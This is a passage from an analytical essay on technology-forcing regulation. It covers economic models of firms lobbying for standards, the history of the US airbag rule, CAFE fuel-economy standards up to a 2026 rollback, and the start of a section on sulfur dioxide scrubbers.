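Without the rule, each firm earns 1/9, or about 0.111. The first firm therefore gains from the rule only if c₂ is more than twice c₁. With unit costs of 0.1 and 0.3, for example, its profit rises to about 0.134, while its rival's falls to 0.028.

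Puller calculated the outcome for a single firm and for two identical firms, using one set of assumed costs. In his results, a standard of 0.90 requires firms to eliminate 90 percent of the pollution damage from each unit they sell.

| Market | Can the regulator commit? | Final standard | Innovation per firm | Share of possible welfare gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | Yes | 0.90 | 0.12 | 98% |
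| One firm | No | 0.77 | 0 | 83% |
| Two firms | Yes | 0.98 | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two firms | No | 0.97 | 0.08 | 99% |

A single firm does no research if the regulator cannot commit to a rule. With two firms, the lack of commitment hardly matters, because a firm that holds back on research risks letting its rival move ahead and bring about a rule that hurts it. When one firm has moderately higher compliance costs, the other does more research if the regulator cannot commit than if it can. But if the cost gap is very large, the regulator gives up on regulating, because a strict rule would leave a monopoly.

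The result also requires that rivals cannot easily copy the innovation. In Puller's example with two identical firms, innovation falls from 0.08 to 0.04 when 40 percent of each firm's technology spills over to the other, and to zero at 80 percent. The model also leaves out uncertainty, since everyone knows everyone else's costs, and it assumes that the regulator cares only about total welfare. Puller chose the cost figures for illustration and warns that the results are sensitive to them, so the model shows that rivalry can offset the ratchet effect but not how often it does.

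His model also suggests that a joint research programme can suppress innovation if it does all the industry's research. It is less dangerous if members can also work alone, since any of them might then get ahead.

A firm can favour a strict standard without having invented anything to meet it. In the 1980s, General Motors and Ford generally opposed the fuel-economy standard of 27.5 miles per gallon, while Chrysler wanted a higher standard than they did. Puller attributes this to Chrysler having dropped many of its large cars early in the decade. Chrysler's support showed that the standard suited its own range of cars, but it is poor evidence of what the standard would cost a company that still sold many large ones.

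### Costly signals and self-serving claims

In *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, Denicolò (2008) considers a government that does not know whether a clean method is cheap or expensive. Two firms do know, and one of them can use the method more cheaply than the other. That firm can give up some profit to adopt the method before any rule requires it, to persuade the government to make it compulsory.

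Early compliance can signal that a method is cheap under four conditions. The better-placed firm must gain from the rule even when the method is expensive, because its rival suffers more. The rule must be worth imposing when the method is cheap but not when it is expensive. The government must be doubtful enough not to regulate without new evidence, and the firm must care enough about later profits to give up some now. Under the first condition, the firm would say the method is cheap whether or not it was, so the government can learn nothing from an announcement alone.

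Early compliance is more convincing because it costs a firm more when its method is expensive. In one of Denicolò's numerical examples, a firm with an expensive method gains by complying early only if profits after the rule count for more than 1.65 times as much as profits before it, as they might if the rule will last a long time. Below that threshold, only a firm with a cheap method complies early, so the government can infer that the method is cheap. Above it, a firm with an expensive method may sometimes comply early too, and the government may then impose a rule that costs more than it is worth.

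By this standard, Volvo's plan to sell 10,000 cars was stronger evidence than Engelhard's test. Engelhard had to pay for a test under conditions it chose, and stood to win orders for millions of converters, while Volvo had to sell its system to drivers and take responsibility for how it performed. However, the cars also helped Volvo meet California's own 1977 limits and compete for buyers, so they were not purely a signal to Congress.

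*For Safety or Profit?* (2019) finds that firms use scientific information strategically to win stricter health and safety standards on their own products. Puller and Denicolò both cite DuPont, which came to support limits on the ozone-depleting chemicals it made. Both also cite an oil company that took part in California's work on cleaner petrol around 1990. The two cases show how hard it is to judge the evidence companies supply.

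Arco had already developed a cleaner petrol and asked the state to base its standard on it, against the wishes of the industry association. Unocal gave the state research in June 1991 indicating that refiners could change certain properties of petrol fairly cheaply to cut emissions. It had applied for a patent the previous December but did not tell the state or the other refiners. That November the state adopted a standard that overlapped with key parts of the patent. Unocal announced in January 1995 that it would collect royalties, and courts later ruled that it could charge 5.75 cents a gallon to refiners that infringed the patent. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, alleged in 2003 that Unocal had hidden its plans to get the standard it wanted.

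Unocal's chemistry may have been sound, but the state needed to know what other refiners would have to pay to use it. A regulator that checks only whether a method works can misjudge the cost of a rule, so it also needs to ask who owns the method and on what terms others can get it. Honda partly answered that question for its engine by granting licences to Ford and Chrysler.

Regulators could also learn about firms' costs from a tax on emissions. Ambec and Coria (2021), in *The informational value of environmental taxes*, point out that a taxed firm may cut pollution beyond what a standard requires, until a further cut would cost as much as the tax. The regulator can then infer the firm's costs from how much it cuts. In their model, the regulator first relaxes the standard so that firms reveal more, then uses what it learns to set a better one.

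## The US airbag rule that stalled

While American carmakers were working on converters, they faced a second technology-forcing rule, on crash protection, which changed their cars much more slowly. The Department of Transportation issued it in November 1970, a few weeks before Congress passed the emission limits. Converters went on sale with the 1975 models, but carmakers did not begin to make airbags standard until the late 1980s. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, consider the two rules almost an ideal "natural experiment", since the same firms faced new federal agencies with new powers at the same time. The comparison is imperfect because airbags, unlike converters, mostly benefit the people who buy them, so carmakers had at least some prospect of selling airbags without a rule.

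### The test and the device

A 1966 law required the department to set car safety standards that were practicable and "stated in objective terms". The department's first crash protection standard, in 1967, required seat belts, but by 1970 only an estimated 25 to 30 percent of motorists wore them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the department's car-safety agency, therefore wanted passive restraints, which protect people without their having to do anything. Examples are the airbag and the automatic seat belt, which is fixed to the door and closes around the occupant.

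The 1970 rule required passive protection for front seats by 1 July 1973 and for all seats by 1 July 1974. Testers would crash a car into a fixed barrier at up to 30 miles per hour, head-on or at an angle of up to 30 degrees, and measure the effects on a dummy 5 feet 9 inches tall. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation*, the appeals judge Peck (1972) lists two further tests for complete protection, a side impact at 20 miles per hour and a rollover at 30 miles per hour. The rule was in form a performance standard, but carmakers argued that only an airbag could meet it, and Peck found nothing in the record to contradict them.

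In less than half a second, an airbag's sensor has to detect a crash, gas has to fill the bag before the occupant hits the wheel or dashboard, and the bag has to deflate. The sensor must also ignore minor bumps. In 1970 NHTSA proposed that bags should not inflate in impacts below 15 miles per hour. A bag that fills fast enough to catch an unbelted man can badly injure someone already close to it, such as a short driver or a child leaning forward. Engineers call such people out-of-position occupants.

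### Moving deadlines, 1969 to 1991

| Decision | Deadline for passive restraints |
|---|---|
| July 1969, first proposal | January 1972 |
| November 1970, final rule | July 1973 for front seats, July 1974 for all |
| March 1971 | August 1973 for the first stage |
| February 1972 | August 1975, with a seat-belt option until then |
| 1975 | August 1976 |
| December 1976 | Suspended indefinitely |
| 1977 | Model year 1982 for large cars, 1984 for all |
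| April 1981 | September 1982 for large cars |
| Later in 1981 | Rescinded |
| 1984 | Phased in over model years 1987 to 1990 |

Some of the early changes had good technical reasons. In 1971 NHTSA moved the first deadline by six weeks to fit the industry's yearly model change, and it admitted that its specifications for the test dummy were inadequate. The Sixth Circuit struck down those specifications in December 1972 and sent them back to the agency. The court accepted that the evidence justified requiring passive restraints. But according to the 1979 decision in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*, it found that the dummies varied too much and failed to reproduce several characteristics of the human body. NHTSA later told Senator Warren Magnuson that the dummy had become its principal focus. NHTSA had to develop part of its test after issuing the rule, whereas the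 EPA could build on a decade of exhaust testing in California.

The seat-belt option did more damage. From August 1973, carmakers could fit belts with an ignition interlock, and most did. It kept the engine from starting until the people in the front had buckled up. Drivers disliked the interlocks so much that in 1974 Congress banned NHTSA from requiring or allowing them. Congress also gave itself a veto over any future standard that carmakers could meet with something other than seat belts.

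General Motors had a working airbag and fitted it to 1,000 Chevrolets for a field test in the 1973 model year. It ordered 100,000 sensor systems from a supplier, Eaton, and offered airbags as an option on some 1974 models. By 1976 it had sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags, even though those cars did not need the unpopular interlock. It then stopped offering airbags and joined the other carmakers in opposing the rule.

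In June 1976 the Department of Transportation (1976) announced that it would propose another one-year extension and hold a hearing on the whole question. In December the Secretary of Transportation, William Coleman, suspended the requirement. He found passive restraints technologically and economically feasible but expected the public to resist them, so he proposed a demonstration with up to 500,000 cars. His successor, Brock Adams, thought the demonstration unnecessary and reinstated the requirement within months. NHTSA estimated in 1977 that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year.

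The next administration reopened the rule in February 1981, citing the industry's economic difficulties, and rescinded it later that year. NHTSA still thought the devices worked, but the industry's plans had changed. In 1977 the agency had assumed that carmakers would put airbags in 60 percent of new cars and automatic belts in the rest, but by 1981 they planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent. Drivers could easily detach most of these belts and leave them off. NHTSA concluded that the rule would cost about $1 billion and might save few lives.

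This was a fair criticism of the rule as written, because a car could pass the test with a device its owner would disable, but it was a weaker reason for having no rule at all. The insurer State Farm sued, and in 1982 an appeals court found that NHTSA had not considered requiring airbags and had given too little thought to belts that drivers could not detach.

In June 1983, the Supreme Court agreed that the rescission was arbitrary. All nine justices joined most of the opinion by White (1983) in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*. It held that an agency revoking a safety standard must examine the evidence and justify the change, just as it must when it issues a standard. This rejected the carmakers' association's argument that judges should review the withdrawal of a rule as lightly as a refusal to make one. The Court left NHTSA free to reconsider, but the rescission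 had already delayed the rule. Before the rescission, carmakers had been preparing to comply in their 1982 models. By October 1982, NHTSA was telling the appeals court, based on the carmakers' statements, that they could not practicably comply before September 1985.

In 1984 Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a compromise rule that required carmakers to put passive restraints in 10 percent of their 1987 models, 25 percent of 1988 models, 40 percent of 1989 models and every car from 1990. Carmakers could still use automatic belts instead of airbags. The requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed suitable seat-belt laws by April 1989. The Justice Department later wrote in a brief that the standard followed nearly 15 years of analysis, rulemaking and litigation.

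This phase-in brought airbags back. Chrysler made them standard in all its domestic cars in 1988, and Ford began installing them the next year. In *Safety Sells*, a history supported by an insurers' institute on whose board he had served, Albaum (2005) writes that airbags beat automatic belts because customers believed they were safer. Lee and colleagues cite a 1989 study by John Graham, who credits the market more than regulation for carmakers' decision to offer airbags. This understates the rule's role, because every 1990 car needed some passive restraint and buyers were mainly choosing which kind. But Albaum also notes that customer demand spread airbags quickly in Canada, Australia and much of Europe, after good experience in the United States.

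Congress finally required airbags by name in 1991, for the driver and front passenger of every car built from September 1997 and every light truck from September 1998. By then the requirement was close to technology-following. Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), find that NHTSA had largely stopped setting new standards by the mid-1980s and turned to recalling defective cars, which courts and politicians accepted more readily. When it resumed rulemaking, it mostly required technologies that carmakers were already installing widely.

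### Deaths caused by early airbags

As passenger airbags became common, they injured and killed some children and small adults. NHTSA adopted a plan to reduce the risks in 1996, and a 1998 statute required the agency to minimise "injuries and deaths caused by air bags". In a notice on the resulting rule, NHTSA describes new injury limits and a family of test dummies in place of the single dummy of an average-sized man. Congress required the phase-in of these advanced airbags to begin by September 2003. The Mercatus Center (1998), a market-oriented research centre, objected during the rulemaking that some crash tests forced carmakers to make airbags too powerful. It wanted NHTSA to consider letting carmakers fit switches so that owners could turn the bags off.

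These deaths are a reason to doubt that NHTSA should have enforced its first deadline. The 1970 rule used only one size of test dummy, so carmakers would probably have designed powerful bags around it and put them in every new car, with even less experience of how they behaved on the road. Millions of families could have had these bags in their cars before anyone understood the danger to small people.

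Waiting did little to remove the danger, though. Controversy over out-of-position occupants was one reason General Motors and Ford dropped airbags in the 1970s, and the problem remained when airbags returned. Few cars had airbags in between, so engineers had little experience to learn from and carmakers had little reason to pay for a solution. Coleman's demonstration, which he intended to win public acceptance, might also have helped with this problem, because it would have put up to fifty times as many airbag cars on the road as General Motors had sold.

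Mashaw and Harfst think the delay may well have led to more deaths. NHTSA's 1980 estimate supports this view: it expected passive restraints to save 9,000 more people a year once every car had them. Even if the true figure were half that, airbags would have had to kill thousands of people a year to cancel the benefit. But the estimate was a forecast by the agency promoting the rule, and the benefit would have arrived slowly as drivers replaced their old cars. There is a stronger case for a large trial followed by an early deadline, with tests that covered children and small adults.

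### Credibility or complexity

Gerard and Lave argue that the airbag rule stalled for political and regulatory reasons, not because the two technologies differed in complexity or cost. As Lee and colleagues summarise the argument, the EPA needed an act of Congress to delay its deadlines, while NHTSA could change its own. Carmakers therefore had more to gain by fighting NHTSA.

The contrast is slightly overstated, since the EPA could also suspend its limits for a year. A bigger difference was what carmakers had to do in the meantime. California's interim emission limits still required catalysts in 1975, so converter makers had customers while the final limits were delayed. NHTSA's interim option let carmakers comply with seat belts, so airbag suppliers depended on how many airbags General Motors could sell.

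Lee and colleagues object that Gerard and Lave treat the technology as a "black box". Carmakers had put airbags in a few cars by 1973, but this did not show that they and their suppliers could make a reliable system for every model. The objection is reasonable, and the later injuries support it. But Lee and colleagues rely on a comparison of patents and do not measure complexity or suppliers' capabilities.

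They found 6,357 successful US patent applications for car safety, from airbags to anti-theft locks, and 2,108 for emission control. Both kinds of patenting rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s and rose again in the 1990s. They then ran a regression similar to their emission study's, but with a separate effect for most years. A positive effect means that year had more patents, relative to the comparison years, than cost and general car patenting would predict.

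| Year effect | Airbags | Seat belts | Catalysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 0.97 | 0.41 | −0.10 |
| 1972 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 1.02 |
| 1973 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 1.14 |
| 1974 | −0.48 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 1975 | −0.71 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 1976 | −1.60 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 1977 | −1.34 | 0.34 | 0.76 |

An effect of 0.97 corresponds to about 2.6 times as many patents as predicted, and −1.60 to about a fifth as many. Airbag patenting was strongest in 1971 and weakened after NHTSA proposed the interlock option that October. Seat-belt patenting strengthened until 1973, the year the option took effect. Catalyst patenting held up until 1977. We would expect this pattern if inventors followed the deadlines they believed in, although firms might also have given up on airbags because they were difficult or because General Motors could not sell them.

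Compliance cost had a coefficient of 0.36 for all safety patents and 0.91 for airbag patents, both statistically significant. The airbag coefficient means that a 10 percent higher compliance cost was associated with about 9 percent more airbag patents the following year. For emission patents, the coefficient was −0.09 and not significant. Lee and colleagues conclude that regulation stimulated airbag invention, contrary to earlier studies that attributed it to the market.

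The regression is too weak to support that conclusion. Its cost measure includes airbags themselves, so it rises whenever carmakers install more of them, whether because of a rule or customer demand. The researchers also used industry totals for each year and estimated a separate effect for nearly every year. The cost coefficient therefore depends on the few remaining years, and any error in it distorts the year effects too. American firms again had unusually many safety patents from 1986 to 1990, but Dole's phase-in coincided with growing customer demand in those years.

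The reasons officials gave are more useful than the patents for deciding between the two accounts. Coleman suspended the rule in 1976 after finding the technology feasible, and NHTSA rescinded it in 1981 without changing its view of whether the devices worked. Suppliers also do not seem to have been the limit in the 1970s, at least at small scale, since General Motors ordered ten times as many sensor systems as it sold airbag cars. Technical difficulty explains some of the delay before 1973, when NHTSA did not yet have an adequate crash-test dummy, and it explains why early airbags hurt people. Gerard and Lave have the stronger case for the decade after 1973, if one adds that most buyers in the 1970s did not want airbags.

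## US fuel-economy standards since 1975

In 1975, while carmakers were still contesting the emission limits and the airbag rule, Congress also began to regulate fuel economy. World oil prices had tripled in 1973 and 1974, and American cars averaged about 13 miles per gallon (mpg). The Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards set a minimum average mpg for all the new vehicles a company sells in a year, so a company can sell inefficient cars if it also sells enough efficient ones.

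The fuel-economy standards forced technology less than the emission limits did, because some small cars already used little fuel. But carmakers lacked a way to reach the required average at acceptable cost with the cars most Americans wanted.

### Averages, fines and credits

Congress wrote the main targets for cars into the law. It required NHTSA to set most later car standards, and the standards for light trucks (pickups and vans, and later sport-utility vehicles), at the "maximum feasible" level. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Files Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration’s Rollback of Fuel Economy* (2026) lists the four factors that NHTSA must weigh: technological feasibility, economic practicability, the effect of other government vehicle standards and the need to conserve energy. The feasibility requirement limits how strict NHTSA's standards can be, but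 it also lets opponents of a weak standard argue in court that the standard is below the maximum feasible level.

The average is a harmonic mean weighted by sales:

fleet average = total vehicles sold ÷ sum over all models of (vehicles sold ÷ mpg)

Suppose a company sells 50,000 small cars that get 40 mpg and 50,000 large cars that get 20 mpg. The simple average is 30, but the large cars burn twice as much fuel over the same distance, and the harmonic mean reflects this:

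100,000 ÷ (50,000/40 + 50,000/20) = 26.7 mpg

If the standard is 27.5 mpg, the company falls short by eight tenths of a mile per gallon. Congress originally set the fine at $5 per tenth for every car sold, so the company owes 8 × $5 × 100,000 = $4 million, or $40 a car. It could avoid the fine by persuading about 4,500 buyers to take a small car instead of a large one. But if it earns $1,000 more on each large car, this would cost it about $4.5 million, and paying the fine would be cheaper. Some carmakers have chosen to pay, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*, and the Obama administration therefore moved to raise the rate.

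A company that beats its standard earns credits, which it can use in later years. Under the standards that followed a 2007 law, it could also sell them to other companies. A buyer would have no reason to pay more for credits than the fine it would otherwise owe, so the fine also limits how much a company can earn by beating its standard.

### From 18 mpg to a standstill, and up again

The first car standards were 18 mpg for model year 1978, 19 for 1979 and 20 for 1980, and they reached 27.5 in 1985. By then petrol was getting cheaper and buyers were returning to large cars. Henderson, a critic of CAFE, wrote in 1985 that General Motors had responded to strong sales of large cars in 1984 by extending its production of small ones. Although Chrysler opposed any relaxation, NHTSA cut the standard to 26 mpg for 1986 to 1988 and 26.5 for 1989. It restored 27.5 for 1990.

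The car standard then stayed at 27.5 miles per gallon for two decades. Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, notes that light-truck standards rose only about 10 percent after 1990. Because buyers were moving from cars to light trucks, the average standard across both had barely changed since 1983.

The government tightened the light-truck standards in 2003, and the 2007 law required a combined average of 35 mpg by 2020. The new standards gave each vehicle a target based on its footprint, the area between its four wheels. The Obama administration brought the schedule forward, to 35.5 mpg by 2016, and in 2012 announced further increases through 2025. The first Trump administration slowed those increases in 2020, and the Biden administration tightened the standards again in 2022 and 2024.

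### Standards or petrol prices

New cars' fuel economy rose quickly between 1975 and the early 1980s, but so did petrol prices. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, points out that governments have raised the standards only when petrol prices were rising, which makes the effects of standards and prices hard to separate. Crandall and colleagues argued in 1986 that price shocks explained essentially all the improvement up to 1983.

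Greene (1990), in *CAFE OR PRICE*, tested this with 15 sets of company data covering 1978 to 1989. In his model, a company loses money if its average departs from the standard, and also if it departs from what buyers want at current petrol prices. Both losses grow with the square of the gap. In simplified form, the company chooses its average m to minimise:

a(m − S)² + b(m − D)²

Here S is the standard, D is the average that buyers would choose, and a and b measure how costly each gap is. The best choice is m = (aS + bD) ÷ (a + b), a weighted average of S and D. Greene estimated that the standards significantly constrained many manufacturers and were perhaps twice as important as petrol prices. He found no evidence that their effect differed before and after 1983.

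He also looked at companies that had little reason to think about the standard because they already beat the one due three years later by at least 1 mpg. A 10 percent rise in petrol prices raised these companies' fuel economy by only about 2 percent in the long run. But companies that already sold mostly efficient cars may have had less room to respond than makers of large ones, so prices alone might have raised General Motors' fuel economy more than this suggests. The economist Jacobsen avoids part of the problem by studying the late 1990s, when petrol was cheap, and finds that the standards still substantially influenced companies' decisions.

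Knittel asked how far fuel economy could have risen if cars had not become heavier and more powerful. He used data on nearly all models sold between 1980 and 2006, about 14,400 observations for cars and 12,600 for light trucks. He regressed the logarithm of mpg on the logarithms of weight, horsepower and torque, with controls for features such as a diesel engine and a separate effect for each year. The year effects show how much further than in 1980 a vehicle of a given weight and power could travel on a gallon.

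With weight and power held at their 1980 levels, fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60 percent by 2006. It actually rose by 15 percent. Between 1980 and 2004, the average new car gained 80 percent in horsepower and 12 percent in weight but less than 6.5 percent in fuel economy. Averaging Knittel's yearly estimates over four periods gives the following rates of technical progress:

| Period | Car standard | Progress per year, cars | Progress per year, light trucks |
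|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–85 | Rose from 20 to 27.5 mpg | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| 1985–90 | Cut to 26, then restored | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 1990–2000 | Unchanged | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 2000–06 | Unchanged | 1.5% | 2.1% |

Progress in cars was more than twice as fast while the standard was rising, but petrol was also expensive then. Knittel regressed each year's progress on the standard and the petrol price. For cars, a 10 percent increase in the standard was associated with about 1.1 percentage points of extra progress that year, and a 10 percent higher petrol price with about 0.3 points. With only 26 years of data, the standard's effect on cars was weakly significant, and he found no significant effect for light trucks. He warns against drawing strong conclusions from these results.

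The standard stopped rising after 1985. Engineers kept improving cars, at a little under half the earlier rate, and companies used most of the gains to make cars more powerful and heavier. A standard that stops rising therefore loses its effect gradually, because once companies can meet it easily, they can put every further improvement into whatever sells best.

Much of the early progress came from wider use of known technology. Knittel notes that front-wheel drive and transmissions with at least four gears became common in the early 1980s, and that fuel injection replaced the carburettor. He also calculated that, if technology kept improving at its average rate, the industry could meet the target set in 2007, 35 mpg by 2020, by reversing less than a quarter of the increase in weight and power since 1980.

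The best evidence that standards themselves change what companies do is Klier and Linn's *The Effect of Vehicle Fuel Economy Standards on Technology Adoption* (2014). They studied four changes: the tighter American standards for light trucks in 2003, those for light trucks and for cars from 2007, and the European Union's first mandatory limits on carbon dioxide from cars. They first estimated the least fuel each vehicle model could use for a given weight and power, and how this changed from year to year. They accounted for design cycles, because a company redesigns an engine only every seven to ten years. Then they compared companies that had to improve a lot to meet the new standard with those that had to improve less.

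All four changes sped up the adoption of fuel-saving technology, although the 2007 standards had a smaller effect on cars than on light trucks. The light-truck standards also led companies to give up horsepower and torque to save fuel. The European limits had a small effect on this trade-off, and the evidence for American cars was mixed. Every company faces the same petrol price in a given year, so comparing companies removes much of the price effect, though perhaps not all, because high prices also do the most harm to companies whose vehicles use the most fuel.

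Klier and Linn also estimated that, for a 10 percent gain in fuel economy, buyers of American light trucks gave up power worth about as much to them as the fuel they saved. For cars, the lost power was worth less than the fuel saved. A study that includes only the price of new parts will therefore understate the compliance cost.

### Light trucks, crash deaths and fuel taxes

The separate standards gave companies a reason to sell vehicles that counted as light trucks. Henderson mentions that General Motors considered building its large station wagon as a truck. *Why CAFE Worked* (Greene 1997), a defence of the standards written at a government laboratory, reports that light trucks grew from 19 percent of sales in 1975 to 41 percent in 1996. Over the same period, cars improved from 15.8 to 28.5 mpg, but light trucks only from 13.7 to 20.5. Greene calculates that the 1996 average would have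 been 1.9 mpg higher if light trucks had kept their 1975 share.

Greene doubts that CAFE caused the shift to light trucks, since they were gaining buyers before 1975 and families liked the new minivans and sport-utility vehicles for reasons unrelated to the standards. Nobody can settle that from sales figures. Whatever the cause, the weak truck standard made the resulting loss in fuel economy larger. Greene finds that the shift would have lowered average fuel economy by only 0.8 mpg if light trucks had improved as much as cars.

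The dispute about safety is harder, because a vehicle's weight affects both the people in it and the people it hits. The average American-made car lost 1,070 pounds between 1975 and 1983, and critics blamed CAFE for additional deaths. A 1997 NHTSA study, which Greene summarises, estimated that making every car 100 pounds lighter and correspondingly smaller would increase deaths by 1.1 percent, while doing the same to every light truck would reduce deaths by 0.3 percent, because lighter trucks do less damage to whatever they hit. Greene shows that taking 500 pounds off light trucks and 66 pounds off cars would leave total deaths about the same.

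He also notes that critics contradict themselves if they credit petrol prices with all the fuel savings before 1983 but blame CAFE for the lighter cars that produced part of those savings. This is a good reply to those critics, but it does not show that CAFE cost no lives. On Greene's own view, the standards were mainly responsible for the improvement, so they must also have caused some of the weight loss. The 1997 study also could not separate weight from size, and a light car with long crumple zones may protect people better than a short light car. Footprint targets reduce the problem, since a company that shrinks a car now faces a stricter target for it.

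Many economists prefer a fuel tax, which encourages people to drive less as well as to buy efficient cars, and affects old cars immediately. Kleit (2010), in *Short And Long Range Impacts Of Increases In The Corporate Average Fuel*, published by a think tank opposed to CAFE, estimated that raising both standards by 3 mpg would save 5.1 billion gallons a year at a net cost of about $3 billion, or 58 cents a gallon. Each additional gallon saved by a larger increase would cost $1.06. On these figures, the 3 mpg increase is worthwhile only if less pollution and less dependence on oil benefit society by at least 58 cents per gallon saved.

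Standards can also cause people to drive more, because each mile costs less. Jacobsen cites an estimate that the extra driving cancels 5 to 10 percent of the savings. *The Effects of the Corporate Average Fuel Efficiency Standards*, a simulation based on American household data from 1984 to 1990, found that driving hardly responded to fuel costs in the short run. That weakens the objection, but it also means a fuel tax would do little at first to reduce driving.

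Kleit's cost estimates would be too high if the market already undersupplies fuel economy, and Greene argues that it does. Using industry data, he finds that a buyer's savings over the life of a car, after paying for the technology, vary by less than $100 across a range of about 5 mpg. Few buyers will study their options closely for so little, and a carmaker that redesigns all its models to save fuel risks losing sales if buyers dislike the result. A standard reduces this risk because rivals have to redesign their cars too. Greene concludes that fuel taxes work best alongside standards, which seems right because a tax affects how much people drive and a standard affects what carmakers offer them.

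### A standard without a penalty

On 4 July 2025, Congress set the maximum fine at zero but left the rest of the statute in place, as the law firm Sidley's *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties for Passenger Cars* explains. NHTSA then told carmakers that they would pay nothing for missing the standards as far back as model year 2022, according to Reuters' *US tells automakers they face no fuel economy penalties for last three* (2025). Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, had paid $190.7 million in fines for 2019 and 2020 alone. A company that had spent money to comply from 2022 on was now worse off than a rival that had not. In 1973, Judge Leventhal had feared the same outcome for Ford if emission limits were relaxed late.

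The second Trump administration then rewrote the standards themselves. NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), signed on 25 September, lowers them for every model year from 2022 to 2031. The National Law Review's *A New Road Ahead* (2026) gives NHTSA's estimates of the averages for 2031, although press reports put the old overall figure at 50.4:

| Required average in 2031, mpg | 2024 standards | 2026 rule |
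|---|---|---|
| Passenger cars | 65.8 | 40.2 |
| Light trucks | 45.4 | 26.4 |
| All vehicles | 49.3 | 34.9 |

From model year 2030, the rule also moves many crossovers, minivans and sport-utility vehicles into the car category. This narrows the light-truck loophole, but companies no longer pay penalties for missing either standard.

NHTSA based the new levels only on what petrol and diesel vehicles can achieve, including hybrids without a plug, because it argues that the law forbids it to count electric cars. California and a coalition of other states, counties and cities sued in October 2026. They argue that NHTSA cannot require electric cars but must count those already on the road when it works out what is feasible. They also object that the new standards are lower than what the American fleet achieved in 2021, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California leads lawsuit challenging Trump’s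 rollback of fuel economy rules* (2026). Such a level seems unlikely to be the maximum feasible unless NHTSA is right about electric cars.

The main carmakers' association supports the rule in court. Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* (2026) cites Transportation Department estimates that the rule will reduce compliance costs by $1,289 per vehicle but add more than $1,600 in fuel costs over the vehicle's life. The rule can still benefit buyers if they value extra power and size enough. Klier and Linn's results for light trucks make this plausible, but the department's figures alone do not show it. The rule took effect on 30 November 2026 with the lawsuits unresolved. Even if California wins, a stricter standard will have little immediate effect unless Congress restores the fine.

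The change also hurts companies that did more than the law required. Tesla, Rivian and Lucid, which make only electric cars, had earned considerable revenue by selling credits. The rule ends trading in credits earned from model year 2028 onward, but other carmakers already had little reason to buy credits because the fine was zero.

Companies may still improve fuel economy without a penalty, because petrol cost about $4.50 a gallon in September 2026 and they also sell cars in countries with stricter rules. But Sue Helper, an economist who studies the industry, expects slower progress. She told NPR (*The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars*, 2026) that American companies will get less practice making the cars buyers will want later. The carmakers' association told the court that its members need "certainty and stability" to plan new models. The rule can hardly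 provide that, because a company that designs an engine in 2026 may still be building it in the mid-2030s, after two more presidential elections, either of which could lead to a new rule.

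## Sulfur dioxide scrubbers and their learning curve

Burning coal releases sulfur dioxide, which irritates the eyes, nose and throat and contributes to acid rain. Power plants have produced about two-thirds of American sulfur dioxide emissions since 1970. A scrubber removes the gas from a plant's exhaust. Drivers recover some of the cost of fuel-saving technology by buying less petrol, but a power company gains nothing from a scrubber unless a rule requires it to cut emissions. Scrubbers are therefore a fairly clean test of whether requirements bring down compliance costs. Researchers have data on those costs going back to the 1970s.

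### How a wet limestone scrubber works

Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, date the first commercial scrubbers to 1926, in Britain. The most common type today uses limestone, which is mostly calcium carbonate. Operators mix ground limestone with water and bring the mixture into contact with the exhaust gas in a large vessel, the absorber. The sulfur dioxide dissolves and reacts with the limestone. Most operators also supply extra oxygen so that the reaction produces gypsum, which they can sell or dump. Rubin, Yeh and colleagues (2004), in *Experience curves for power plant emission control technologies*, give the overall reaction:

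SO₂ + CaCO₃ + 2H₂O + ½O₂ → CO₂ + CaSO₄·2H₂O

The chemistry is simple in principle, but early scrubbers often broke down. The wet, acidic conditions corroded the equipment, and solids coated surfaces (scaling) and blocked the flow (plugging). Taylor and colleagues report that operators sometimes had to shut down a unit after a few days and clear it with shovels, jackhammers or dynamite. Duquesne Light, a Pennsylvania power company, began experimenting with a scrubber at its Phillips station in 1970 and spent about $42 million on it. The scrubber was still out of service much of the time when the EPA reviewed it, according to the Third Circuit's 1975 ruling in *Duquesne Light Company v. Environmental Protection Agency*.

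Staffing was part of the trouble. In the late 1970s a typical company had its boiler crew run the scrubber under a mechanical engineer, although the main problems were chemical. By the 1980s companies were hiring chemical engineers or training operators specifically to run scrubbers.

### The 1971 and 1979 standards for new plants

In December 1971 the EPA limited new coal plants to 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat in the fuel, about 75 percent less than the average plant then emitted. The law required the agency to base the limit on technology that had been "adequately demonstrated". Only three commercial scrubbers were running at American power plants that year, and power companies sued, arguing that these were not an adequate demonstration.

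The 1971 limit was a performance standard, so a company could meet it by installing a scrubber, burning coal that was naturally low in sulfur, or cleaning some of the sulfur out of the coal first. States set their own limits for existing plants, and some were stricter. Pennsylvania's limit would have required Duquesne Light and two other companies to put scrubbers on all their coal plants in the state. Duquesne Light expected its prices to rise by 23 percent, and one of the others expected almost 35 percent. The Third Circuit sent Pennsylvania's plan back to the EPA because the agency had not considered how such increases would affect the companies and their customers. But a year later, in *Union Electric*, the Supreme Court accepted that states could set infeasible limits, and Taylor and colleagues think this legal certainty helped create a market for scrubbers.

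In 1977 Congress told the EPA to require a percentage reduction as well. Under the resulting 1979 standard, a new plant had to remove 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide that its coal would otherwise produce, or 70 percent if its final emissions were below 0.6 pounds. The 1.2-pound limit still applied. Two hypothetical plants show the difference:
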